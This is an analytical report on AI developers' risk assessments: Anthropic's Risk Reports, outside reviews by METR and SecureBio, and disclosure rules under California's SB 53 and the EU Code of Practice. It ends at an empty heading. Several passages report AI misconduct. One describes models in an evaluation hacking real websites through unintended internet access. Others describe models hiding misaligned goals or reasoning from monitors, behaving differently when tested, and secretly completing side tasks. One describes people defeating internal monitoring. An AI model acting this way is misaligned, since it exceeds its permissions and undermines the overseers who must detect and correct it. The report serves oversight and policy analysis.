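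Anthropic prioritises this threat despite its low likelihood because it could do great damage and is hard to defend against. But Anthropic acknowledges that it had "not yet developed detailed threat models" of the kinds of AI help that would matter most, which made its tests hard to interpret. On questions about creative biology, Opus 4.6 scored 0.603, more than four times the 0.14 that human PhDs scored. Anthropic called this a weak signal because it was unclear how the score related to a threshold.

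Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons as low with substantial uncertainty, higher than its rating for known weapons. Its models are less able to help with novel weapons, but it had not extended its strongest filters to every use that might contribute to one. It worried that doing so could hold back useful life sciences research, and was unsure whether any way of making the risk very low would be worth the downsides for society.

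Overall, Anthropic concluded that its continued development and release of AI passed a cost-benefit test for society. It cautioned that its work might speed up AI development elsewhere, because competitors could copy its models or attract more investment. The four ratings do not include this effect. Anthropic found it difficult to analyse and was unsure whether faster progress would increase or reduce the overall risk.

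### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. The 186-page report covers Model 2, an internal model that appears to be more powerful than the company's best released models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2. Companies normally publish system cards for models they release, so a company-wide report is a more natural place to find information about an unreleased one.

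The biggest change in the reasoning is a formal model of misalignment. thezvi quotes Anthropic's definition, which applies to specific computations. A computation is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave).

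Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm that it expects misaligned computations to cause after safeguards. It separates misalignment that someone deliberately engineers from misalignment that emerges naturally, then divides the natural kind by whether it works through one of the eight pathways. For the pathways it covers, Anthropic considers three types of misalignment and breaks the risk from each into three factors:

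risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Misalignment is severe if it could contribute to one of the pathways. Tests should reveal pervasive misalignment, which appears across a wide range of situations, but could miss context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in narrow ones.

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share that safeguards miss |
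|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No separate rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with probability | Low |

Most of these ratings depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately get around the company's oversight. If so, the absence of warning signs is good evidence that severe misalignment is rare. Otherwise, the estimates of both the probability and the share that safeguards miss are too low.

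Suppose, with invented figures, that pervasive misalignment has a 1% chance of occurring and would cause 1,000 units of harm, and that safeguards would miss 40% of it. The risk is 1% × 1,000 × 40% = 4 units. If models are good at hiding misalignment, the probability might be 5% and the share missed 90%, which raises the risk more than elevenfold, to 45 units. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that if it is wrong in assuming models are not good at hiding, many of its other claims would fail too.

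Anthropic does not set the final rating by formula alone. Its claims imply that the risk from the eight pathways is very low, but Anthropic chose to rate it low because its uncertainty had grown. Axios reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its overall rating for misalignment from very low to low. In April, Anthropic had rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models. In June, it corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 from "low" to "very low" to match the rest of the card. Seven weeks later, it published the low rating in the Risk Report.

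The scope of the sabotage threat also narrowed. In February it included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Mythos Preview, and the August report both leave these out. Anthropic therefore gave a higher rating to a narrower threat. thezvi thinks the exclusion is a serious gap because much of the damage in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was incidental to what the agents were trying to do.

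thezvi also objects to Anthropic's claim that its threat modelling is sufficient. He finds the eight pathways useful, but points out that Anthropic designed its arguments with those pathways in mind. Success against them is weak evidence about threats nobody thought of. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour as reliably as it claims. In one evaluation, its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. This is good evidence against the monitoring of evaluations, though the monitoring of ordinary internal work may be better.

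### The gap in the biological filters

The August report also revealed a failure in Anthropic's protections against biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted eleven months. Anthropic introduced its stronger filters in May 2025 and published the August report fifteen months later, so an unbroken gap of that length must have included February 2026, when the company said it expected filter failures to be rare.

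The count of 133 million exchanges does not measure the danger, because contractors are a much smaller group than the public and most of their conversations probably had nothing to do with weapons. The number of people with access and what they asked would be more useful. The gap does show that a developer can argue carefully about jailbreaks and still miss a simpler problem, in this case a group of users whose conversations the filters did not cover.

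rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the new rating for known weapons as a retroactive downgrade of the company's safety verdict, and reports that it did not go above low. The post also says that automated research "stays" at low, with less confidence because Anthropic's best tests no longer distinguish between its strongest models. But the February rating was very low, so this risk appears to have risen too.

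### Why the misalignment reasoning is more formal

The weapons sections have no formula like the one for misalignment. In February, Anthropic based its case about weapons on historical comparisons, expert advice and test results, and the August report again treats weapons less formally than misalignment. But the weapons reasoning includes more real-world figures, such as deaths, economic losses, trial scores and how often jailbreaks might be available, while the misalignment ratings are mostly words such as "low" and "somewhat low". The formula makes it easier to see which assumptions matter, but it doesn't add evidence for them.

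Part of the difference probably comes from what Anthropic can observe. Sabotage would happen largely on systems the company controls, where it can read logs and test its monitoring, while a weapons attack depends on outsiders and on laboratory work the company cannot see. Publishing threat models for misalignment is also safer, because a general list of ways a model might undermine its developer gives little help to a terrorist.

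Secrecy does not explain all of it, though. Anthropic could apply a similar formula to known weapons by multiplying the number of attempts, the increase in the chance of success, the expected harm and the share of attackers who get past its safeguards. It could publish the formula with words instead of numbers, as it did for misalignment, without identifying any laboratory step. Readers could then see whether the low rating depends mainly on few attempts, limited help from the model, or the safeguards.

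### Other developers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta do not appear to publish company-wide risk reports. The closest documents are OpenAI's system cards and its November post on safeguards, Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro, and Meta's framework. None of them assesses the current risk from all of a company's models.

This is partly because Anthropic's policy requires a regular report on the whole company, while its rivals' published assessments mostly accompany individual models. The time required may matter too, since the pilot took six months to cover one threat. Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid a report that requires them to describe their own failures. Anthropic's August report led to headlines about unfiltered contractor conversations. Initially sceptical of the reports, thezvi now values them because Anthropic discloses so much that it did not have to.

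Anthropic has its own reason to accept that drawback, because it gave up its unilateral commitments and now asks outsiders to judge its decisions by the reasoning it publishes. A company that still relied on fixed thresholds would have less need for such a report. Anthropic's next report is due by mid-February 2027.

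## Redacted material and the outside reviewers who see it

Anthropic has let a few outside organisations read parts of its threat analysis that the public cannot see. Their reviews are the best independent evidence of whether the redacted material would change a reader's mind. These reviews matter because Risk Reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself, as the research organisation GovAI points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

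### Anthropic's rules for redaction and review

In its policy, Anthropic gives four reasons for removing material from the public version of a Risk Report:

- legal obligations, such as export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with third parties
- intellectual property, including technical details of its models and training methods
- public safety, when someone could use the information to cause harm
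- the privacy of individuals

Anthropic says its reasons for redacting material are not limited to these four. It aims to keep redactions to a minimum, and since July 2026 its policy has required it to disclose each one. It also tries to give a short reason for each, but warns that many will be very general.

Only redactions made for public safety concern information hazards. Redactions made for intellectual property protect the company, but they can remove information that matters just as much to a reader. For example, the amount of computing power used to train a model is a trade secret, but it is also evidence of how far the model may have advanced beyond the last one.

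At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the complete text of each Risk Report. All staff with regular security clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. Until July 2026 they received the complete text too, but Anthropic decided that some information important to the risk assessment was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

Anthropic calls a report "significantly redacted" if it omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that someone with only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member in charge of the policy), the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that a report meets this description. Anthropic notes that employees who have read the full text can raise concerns. The standard is sensible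 because it depends on what the reader loses rather than how many words are missing. In the invented fraud example, removing just the 1% baseline would make the threshold impossible to check.

Under the rule on redacted reports, Anthropic has to bring in an outside reviewer only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research. Weapons-related abilities do not count, so Anthropic could remove most of its reasoning about biological weapons from a report without triggering a review under this rule, unless one of the models had also crossed the research threshold. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to ask for a review whether or not a report meets these conditions.

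It is unclear whether the rule now applies. Anthropic said in a November filing that it had met the research threshold, but the filing concerned the company's research as a whole. The rule refers to models, so Anthropic could argue that the rule has not yet taken effect.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers with the Trust's approval. Reviewers must understand how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead, and they must have reasons to be candid, which rules out teams that depend entirely on working with Anthropic and similar companies. Reviewing organisations, individual reviewers and their managers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also cannot have close personal relationships with anyone who works there.

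In a full review, Anthropic sends the report to the reviewer within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and removes only what the law or its own legal rights require. It may divide the report among several reviewers, as long as at least one reads each part. It asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Reviewers assess the evidence and the reasoning, and say whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance and whether any of them matter to a disagreement. They cannot reveal confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct.

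Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, and any plans to develop or release models, before the board and the outside reviewer receive the report, which limits what a review can change. Anthropic says it will try to have reviewers finish before the board considers the report.

### METR's review of the pilot report

Bowman and colleagues released their 2025 sabotage report with two reviews, one by colleagues at Anthropic and one by METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a process that ran from 20 August to 28 October. Anthropic gave a small METR team the full report, the version it planned to publish, a draft of the internal review, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy.

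METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce an ability relevant to the tests. Anthropic's answers remain private. METR planned to check them by interviewing staff who had not seen them, but completed only one interview before publishing. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised the report. Such pressure can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, which makes monitoring less reliable. Readers of the public report could not have found the mistake.

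METR called the redactions relatively small but did not give a number. The redactions covered how Anthropic filters its training data, how it trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and the status of its internal research. Anthropic said it redacted this material to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR accepted both reasons and thought publishing the details would have brought little benefit or done harm.

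Some of the redacted details mattered to METR's conclusions. They concerned the increase in effective computing power behind Opus 4 and the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR agreed that these should stay private but recommended that Anthropic summarise them. The public report now states that METR received an estimate of the increase. METR could not verify the estimate, so it had to take part of the argument on trust.

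METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might act on bad motives without putting them into words, which would make clean records weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed. It also found that Anthropic had not explained why it judged that undermining safety research or tampering with training data would be complex for the model. That explanation falls under the fourth question on the rationale checklist, about what blocks the harm. METR had the full text, so the explanation was missing from the argument itself rather than redacted.

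### METR's review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic withheld five passages from the public version of its February 2026 sabotage report, citing intellectual property for four and public safety for one. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concludes that publishing any of the five would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk.

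METR had a few minor objections. It found that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. The public safety passage also concerned Anthropic's own operational security, and METR wanted the label to include that. METR also thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside.

Anthropic's private answers to METR's questions affected the review more than the redacted passages did. One of METR's more than two dozen questions was about the search for training environments that reward power-seeking, which Anthropic had said failed to run on a few environments. Anthropic told METR that the search had failed on 4% of them, and that people had checked those for anything more worrying than in the rest. METR then downgraded an objection from significant to minor.

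Opus 4.6 did significantly better than its predecessors in a test of whether it could secretly complete suspicious side tasks. Anthropic told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This answer made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to suspect unnoticed problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

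Anthropic's redaction notices do not cover answers like these, because the answers were never in the report. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included them. A reader who counts five redactions therefore knows how much Anthropic removed, but not how much relevant information it never included.

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. It was unsure, though, about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests, because the model might recognise artificial scenarios and behave differently in them.

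METR also questioned a survey that Anthropic used as evidence that the model could not replace a junior researcher. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees thought it could do so within three months, even with better tools. According to the model's system card, five had at first said that this was likely or already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR was concerned that the follow-up might have pressured them. METR did not need special access to find this, because Anthropic had published both accounts.

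Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft review, and the changes removed two significant objections and six minor ones. METR published reviews of both versions and recommends the review of the original, which shows more clearly how well Anthropic reasoned without outside help (METR, 2026).

### METR's review of the section on automated research

In May 2026 METR reviewed the section of the February Risk Report in which Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR had access to non-public evidence, including material from its earlier review, but had no specific redactions to assess this time. The public could therefore read the same argument that METR reviewed.

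In the most critical of its three reviews, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's argument depended on a staff survey with too few participants and insufficiently detailed answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's larger objection was that Anthropic's threat model overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key area. The March review had a similar weakness, since METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It is reasonable to be reassured by evidence from public use, but a company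 doesn't have that evidence when deciding whether to release a model.

METR has since reviewed two sections of the August Risk Report. It published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October, 67 days after the report appeared, and its review of the automated research section on 5 November, 83 days after. Anthropic plans to issue a new report every three to six months, so at least a third of the planned interval between reports had passed before METR published its review of the misalignment section.

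### METR's report on four companies

METR also ran its own assessment, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk that AI agents inside these companies might start operating without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI.

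METR wrote a confidential report for each company. Each company then decided which non-public facts about itself METR could disclose, and METR used the approved facts in a single public report. The companies could not veto that report, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

The companies still had considerable influence. Any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving its facts. They could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR told readers only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says this removed some interesting details that supported its main claims.

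METR acknowledged that it set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies because it depends on good relationships with them. It also acknowledged that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Readers of the Opus 4.6 review know that five passages are missing from Anthropic's report, but readers of the Frontier Risk Report cannot tell how many facts the companies withheld. However, the Frontier Risk Report gives them an outside assessment of OpenAI, Google and Meta as well as Anthropic. METR tentatively plans to repeat the process in late 2026.

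### Who has reviewed the chemical and biological sections

None of these METR reviews covers chemical or biological weapons, the subject on which developers have the strongest case for secrecy. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio has begun to fill this gap. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October 2026 that SecureBio had published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous Risk Report and was reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August report.

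SecureBio works under tighter restrictions than METR. Anthropic has placed it in the lowest of three access tiers, in which evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the current review. SecureBio's independence is also open to question because it may be reviewing reasoning it helped to shape. Anthropic consulted SecureBio's experts about what holds attackers back when it activated stronger protections in 2025.

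System cards seem to receive less outside scrutiny on this subject. *Review of the CB risk determination* (2026), posted on LessWrong and the MCNAIR website, examined Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. Using only public evidence, the reviewers agreed that it probably had not, but noted that the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons.

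The reviewers also suspected that one automated test, on designing RNA sequences, underestimated the model. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model could use tools for up to two hours and process up to one million tokens (small units of text). The reviewers put the price of those tokens at $50 and a scientist's pay at $150 to $250 an hour. They estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. Anthropic could answer this objection, without revealing anything about making a weapon, by publishing how the score changes with a larger budget.

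They were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of the model's chemical and biological abilities, although it had let outsiders test a near-final version for other risks. They recommended giving an outside assessor all the non-public data behind the decision, along with answers to follow-up questions, and cited SecureBio's review of a Risk Report in support.

### Evaluators inside the companies

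On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea. At the end of the month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House document that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that this work has no uniform rules, and that evaluators face an imbalance of power and potential conflicts of interest.

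According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's rules for Risk Report reviewers exclude organisations with a financial interest in the company. The joint business fits poorly with that standard, whether or not the rules cover embedded evaluators.

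METR's arrangement avoids some of these conflicts. METR says in *Featured Research* that it does not accept payment for its work on AI models, although companies give it access and free usage. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it does not need Anthropic's money.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. It fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to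 share such details when the stakes justify it.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer. Clubic notes that Anthropic concedes the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that Anthropic chose METR and Accenture, whereas a bank does not choose its examiners.

The terms for publishing findings have become more favourable to METR, though SecureBio's remain restrictive.

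| Arrangement | What the company controls |
|---|---|
| METR's pilot review, October 2025 | Anthropic checked the review before publication and changed nothing |
| METR's Opus 4.6 review, March 2026 | Anthropic could veto publication; METR rephrased one minor point to reveal less |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | No veto over the report; each company approved the non-public facts about itself |
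| METR's embedded team, October 2026 | No veto; Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| SecureBio's current review, October 2026 | Anthropic must approve publication |

These terms took some negotiation. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they worried about leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow reviewers to interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access.

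OpenAI has moved more slowly. In October it said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks. It had just fired three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed OpenAI had dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make other employees reluctant to speak to evaluators, and Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were already afraid to.

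OpenAI allows some outside testing. On 22 October, METR published the results of a project in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, tried for three weeks to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found several new vulnerabilities. A three-week test of one system is useful, but it gives outsiders much less opportunity to examine the company's reasoning about its thresholds.

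### The dispute over pathway detail

The argument for withholding pathway details is that publishing them could help someone cause harm, and it is strongest for biology. For novel weapons, Anthropic plans to identify the most concerning pathways and share them with policymakers.

Sharing the details with reviewers also increases the risk of a leak. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers did not reach any sensitive information. As a precaution, its embedded team keeps its findings even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

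The opposing argument is that secrecy also hides weak reasoning. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's tests of biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The companies had not published enough about their other tests for outsiders to interpret the results.

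A hidden assumption can also be wrong. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey (2025) challenge the importance of tacit knowledge as a barrier to making biological weapons and argue that safety assessments relying on this barrier may create a false sense of security. Outsiders can have this debate only because developers have said, at least in general terms, what they think holds attackers back.

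A developer could state who it fears, what type of obstacle stops them and how likely an attack is, while keeping the specific steps secret. For example, it could cite "practical laboratory skill" as an obstacle, which would help an attacker very little, without naming the procedure at which most people fail, which would help much more.

Developers already publish some of this, as Anthropic does in its policy's threshold for novel weapons. CSET's *Key Takeaways from "Anticipating Biological Risk"* summarises a public report describing the steps that lead to harm from pathogens and toxins, and the corresponding safeguards. CSET evidently thought a general account of these steps was safe to publish.

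When Anthropic leaves out the likelihood of an attack, it says this is because the methods for estimating it are uncertain, not because publishing it would endanger the public. Publishing a probability could still do some harm, since announcing that most novices would succeed with an AI's help might encourage some to try. Publishing a broad range would reduce this risk and still be more useful than the word "plausible".

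The redactions METR examined offer limited support to both sides. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic cited public safety for only one of the five redacted passages, so information hazards explain less of the missing text than commercial interests do. But METR found the weakest evidence in the unredacted text, in the staff surveys and the claim that the model could not conceal its goals, and did not find that the redactions were hiding a bad argument.

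Those reports concerned sabotage by AI, and a general description of how that could happen is relatively safe to publish. Anthropic's section on known biological and chemical weapons is a better test of the information hazard argument. In that section, the company redacted one item from its list of ways around its safeguards, a redaction that protects the safeguards and does not conceal a step in making a weapon.

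The more important gap in the weapons sections is information that Anthropic never included. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic has a more detailed analysis of the obstacles facing novices than the broad one it published. The detail on novel weapons was missing because nobody had finished the work. If Anthropic had not admitted this, readers could easily have assumed that the detail was too dangerous to publish.

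Anthropic's test for a significantly redacted report concerns only what the company removes, so it does not address this problem. An outside reviewer could address it by confirming that a detailed analysis of the obstacles exists and judging its quality, without describing the obstacles. SecureBio is well placed to do this for the August report, but under its current terms it would need Anthropic's approval to publish its conclusions.

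## What governments receive, by law and by agreement

Anthropic chose METR and SecureBio to review its work and agreed with each on terms for publishing their findings. Governments are in a stronger position. California requires the largest developers to publish some of their reasoning and to file risk summaries privately. The European Union expects much fuller documents from companies that sign its Code of Practice. Companies also voluntarily share models and sensitive findings with governments, and most of that exchange stays private.

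### What California makes public

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI laws, includes a rough list of threats in its definition of catastrophic risk. The risk must be a foreseeable and material one that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things:

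- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

This definition covers much smaller disasters than the companies' own policies, such as OpenAI's, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

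The definition also leaves out some threats that developers take seriously. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a criminal group directs at every stage may fall outside it. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI were most worried about roughly this kind of attacker. The definition requires a "single incident", so the thousands of separate phone calls in the invented fraud example would probably not count together, however much money the victims lost.

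SB 53 excludes information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, a broad category of AI model that includes those behind chatbots. A company therefore can't excuse its model's help by pointing to what a rival's chatbot provides. Anthropic's 2023 footnote about other companies' models served the same purpose. California's baseline shifts as websites and textbooks improve, while OpenAI's stays at the tools of 2021.

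Each large developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including defining and assessing capability thresholds, applying safeguards, using outside assessors, protecting unreleased model weights and managing risks from models it uses internally. It does not have to publish its threat models or defend the thresholds it chose. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures.

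A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In the fraud example, a developer could therefore set its threshold at 3% without explaining why, but would have to justify moving it to 5%. That justification might reveal a lot, because it is hard to explain why 5% is acceptable without saying something about the baseline and the tolerable loss.

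The company must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report includes routine details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their framework. They can include all this in a system card, so companies that already published detailed cards had little to add.

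SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether they are following their framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. This gives outsiders some reason to trust what companies publish, although a company can avoid making such statements by publishing less. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) argues that transparency alone is insufficient. The framework must describe how the company uses outside assessors, but a company could meet this requirement while giving them a small role.

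*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws and bills up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, helps explain why SB 53 requires so little that is new. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. New York's RAISE Act will add another set of state rules on safety frameworks and incident reports when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois lawmakers have taken up frontier AI in SB 315.

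### What only California's officials see

Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know.

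Only Anthropic appears to publish regular reports that cover unreleased models, so California should learn about the risks of other companies' internal models through these filings, even if the public does not.

The officials receive only a summary, which may contain less about a threat model than Anthropic's public Risk Report does. The duty applies to "any assessment", so what the office learns also depends on how thoroughly the company assessed the risk.

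Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. These reports could provide evidence from actual incidents for sabotage threat models, which companies now argue about mostly from tests.

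A company may redact the documents it publishes under SB 53 to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify what it removed, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could later check whether the company had a good reason, but officials do not automatically see the unredacted text.

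### What the EU's AI Office should receive

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025. Companies can show that they comply by following the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or by other methods. According to the Commission's page on the Code, the chapter concerns only the small number of providers whose models fall under the AI Act's rules on systemic risk.

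Before it puts a model on the market, a company that signs the Code must write scenarios, model the pathways and estimate the risk for at least four threats: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It suggests using historical incidents, expert interviews, forecasts and literature reviews as evidence alongside tests of the model.

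Signatories need only an "appropriate" number of scenarios at an "appropriate" level of detail, so one company might send two broad scenarios about biological weapons and another might send twenty specific ones. The AI Office would have to decide whether two were enough.

The company must put its risk tiers and its justification for them in its Framework. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond the model's current capabilities. The Framework must also include an estimate of when the company will build a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached, along with the assumptions behind the estimate. The company must send the AI Office the unredacted Framework within five business days of confirming it.

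Each model then needs a Model Report, which the AI Office should receive by the time the model goes on the market. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, but the company has to send its reasons for proceeding straight away. The report includes:

- a detailed justification of why the risk is acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail
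- the results of the risk modelling and the estimates of probability and severity
- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities
- all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test

A signatory must tell the AI Office in advance what conditions would make its justification fail, which is close to what thezvi asked Anthropic to publish about its verdict on novel weapons. The signatory must update the report if one of those conditions comes true. For its most capable models, it must also do so at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

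If the Code covered the invented fraud, the AI Office should receive the estimate of 1,000 attempts, the 1% baseline and an explanation of the $1 million tolerance. Under SB 53, the company could publish the 3% threshold and the 4% test result without the baseline, so a reader in California could not judge whether the threshold was sensible, as the AI Office could. But a company could also give the AI Office only the word "moderate" when the Office needed a number.

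Companies cannot redact a Model Report for the AI Office unless a national security law requires it. EU confidentiality rules protect the information once the office has it. The public version contains much less. A signatory has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and may remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It need not publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The wording seems to let the company decide, at least at first, whether publication is necessary.

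| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Public, for the company | The framework itself, with any redactions explained | A summary of the Framework, where necessary |
| Public, for each model | A transparency report with summaries of risk assessments | A summary of the Model Report, where necessary |
| Officials only | Summaries of internal-use risk, and incident reports | The full Framework and Model Report, and incident reports |
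| Can a company withhold text from officials? | Yes, because they receive summaries | Only where national security law requires it |

The Code covers internal models less well than SB 53 does, because the deadline for a Model Report depends on when a company puts the model on the market. A company that kept its strongest model for its own researchers might have to send California a summary of the risk before it had to send the AI Office a Model Report.

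The AI Office could do little to enforce any of this during the first year. The Commission's enforcement powers, including requests for information, access to models and recalls, would begin only on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can now demand documents from companies whether or not they signed the Code. A request for information shows what officials wanted to know, but outsiders may never see the company's answer.

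### One OpenAI document for two governments

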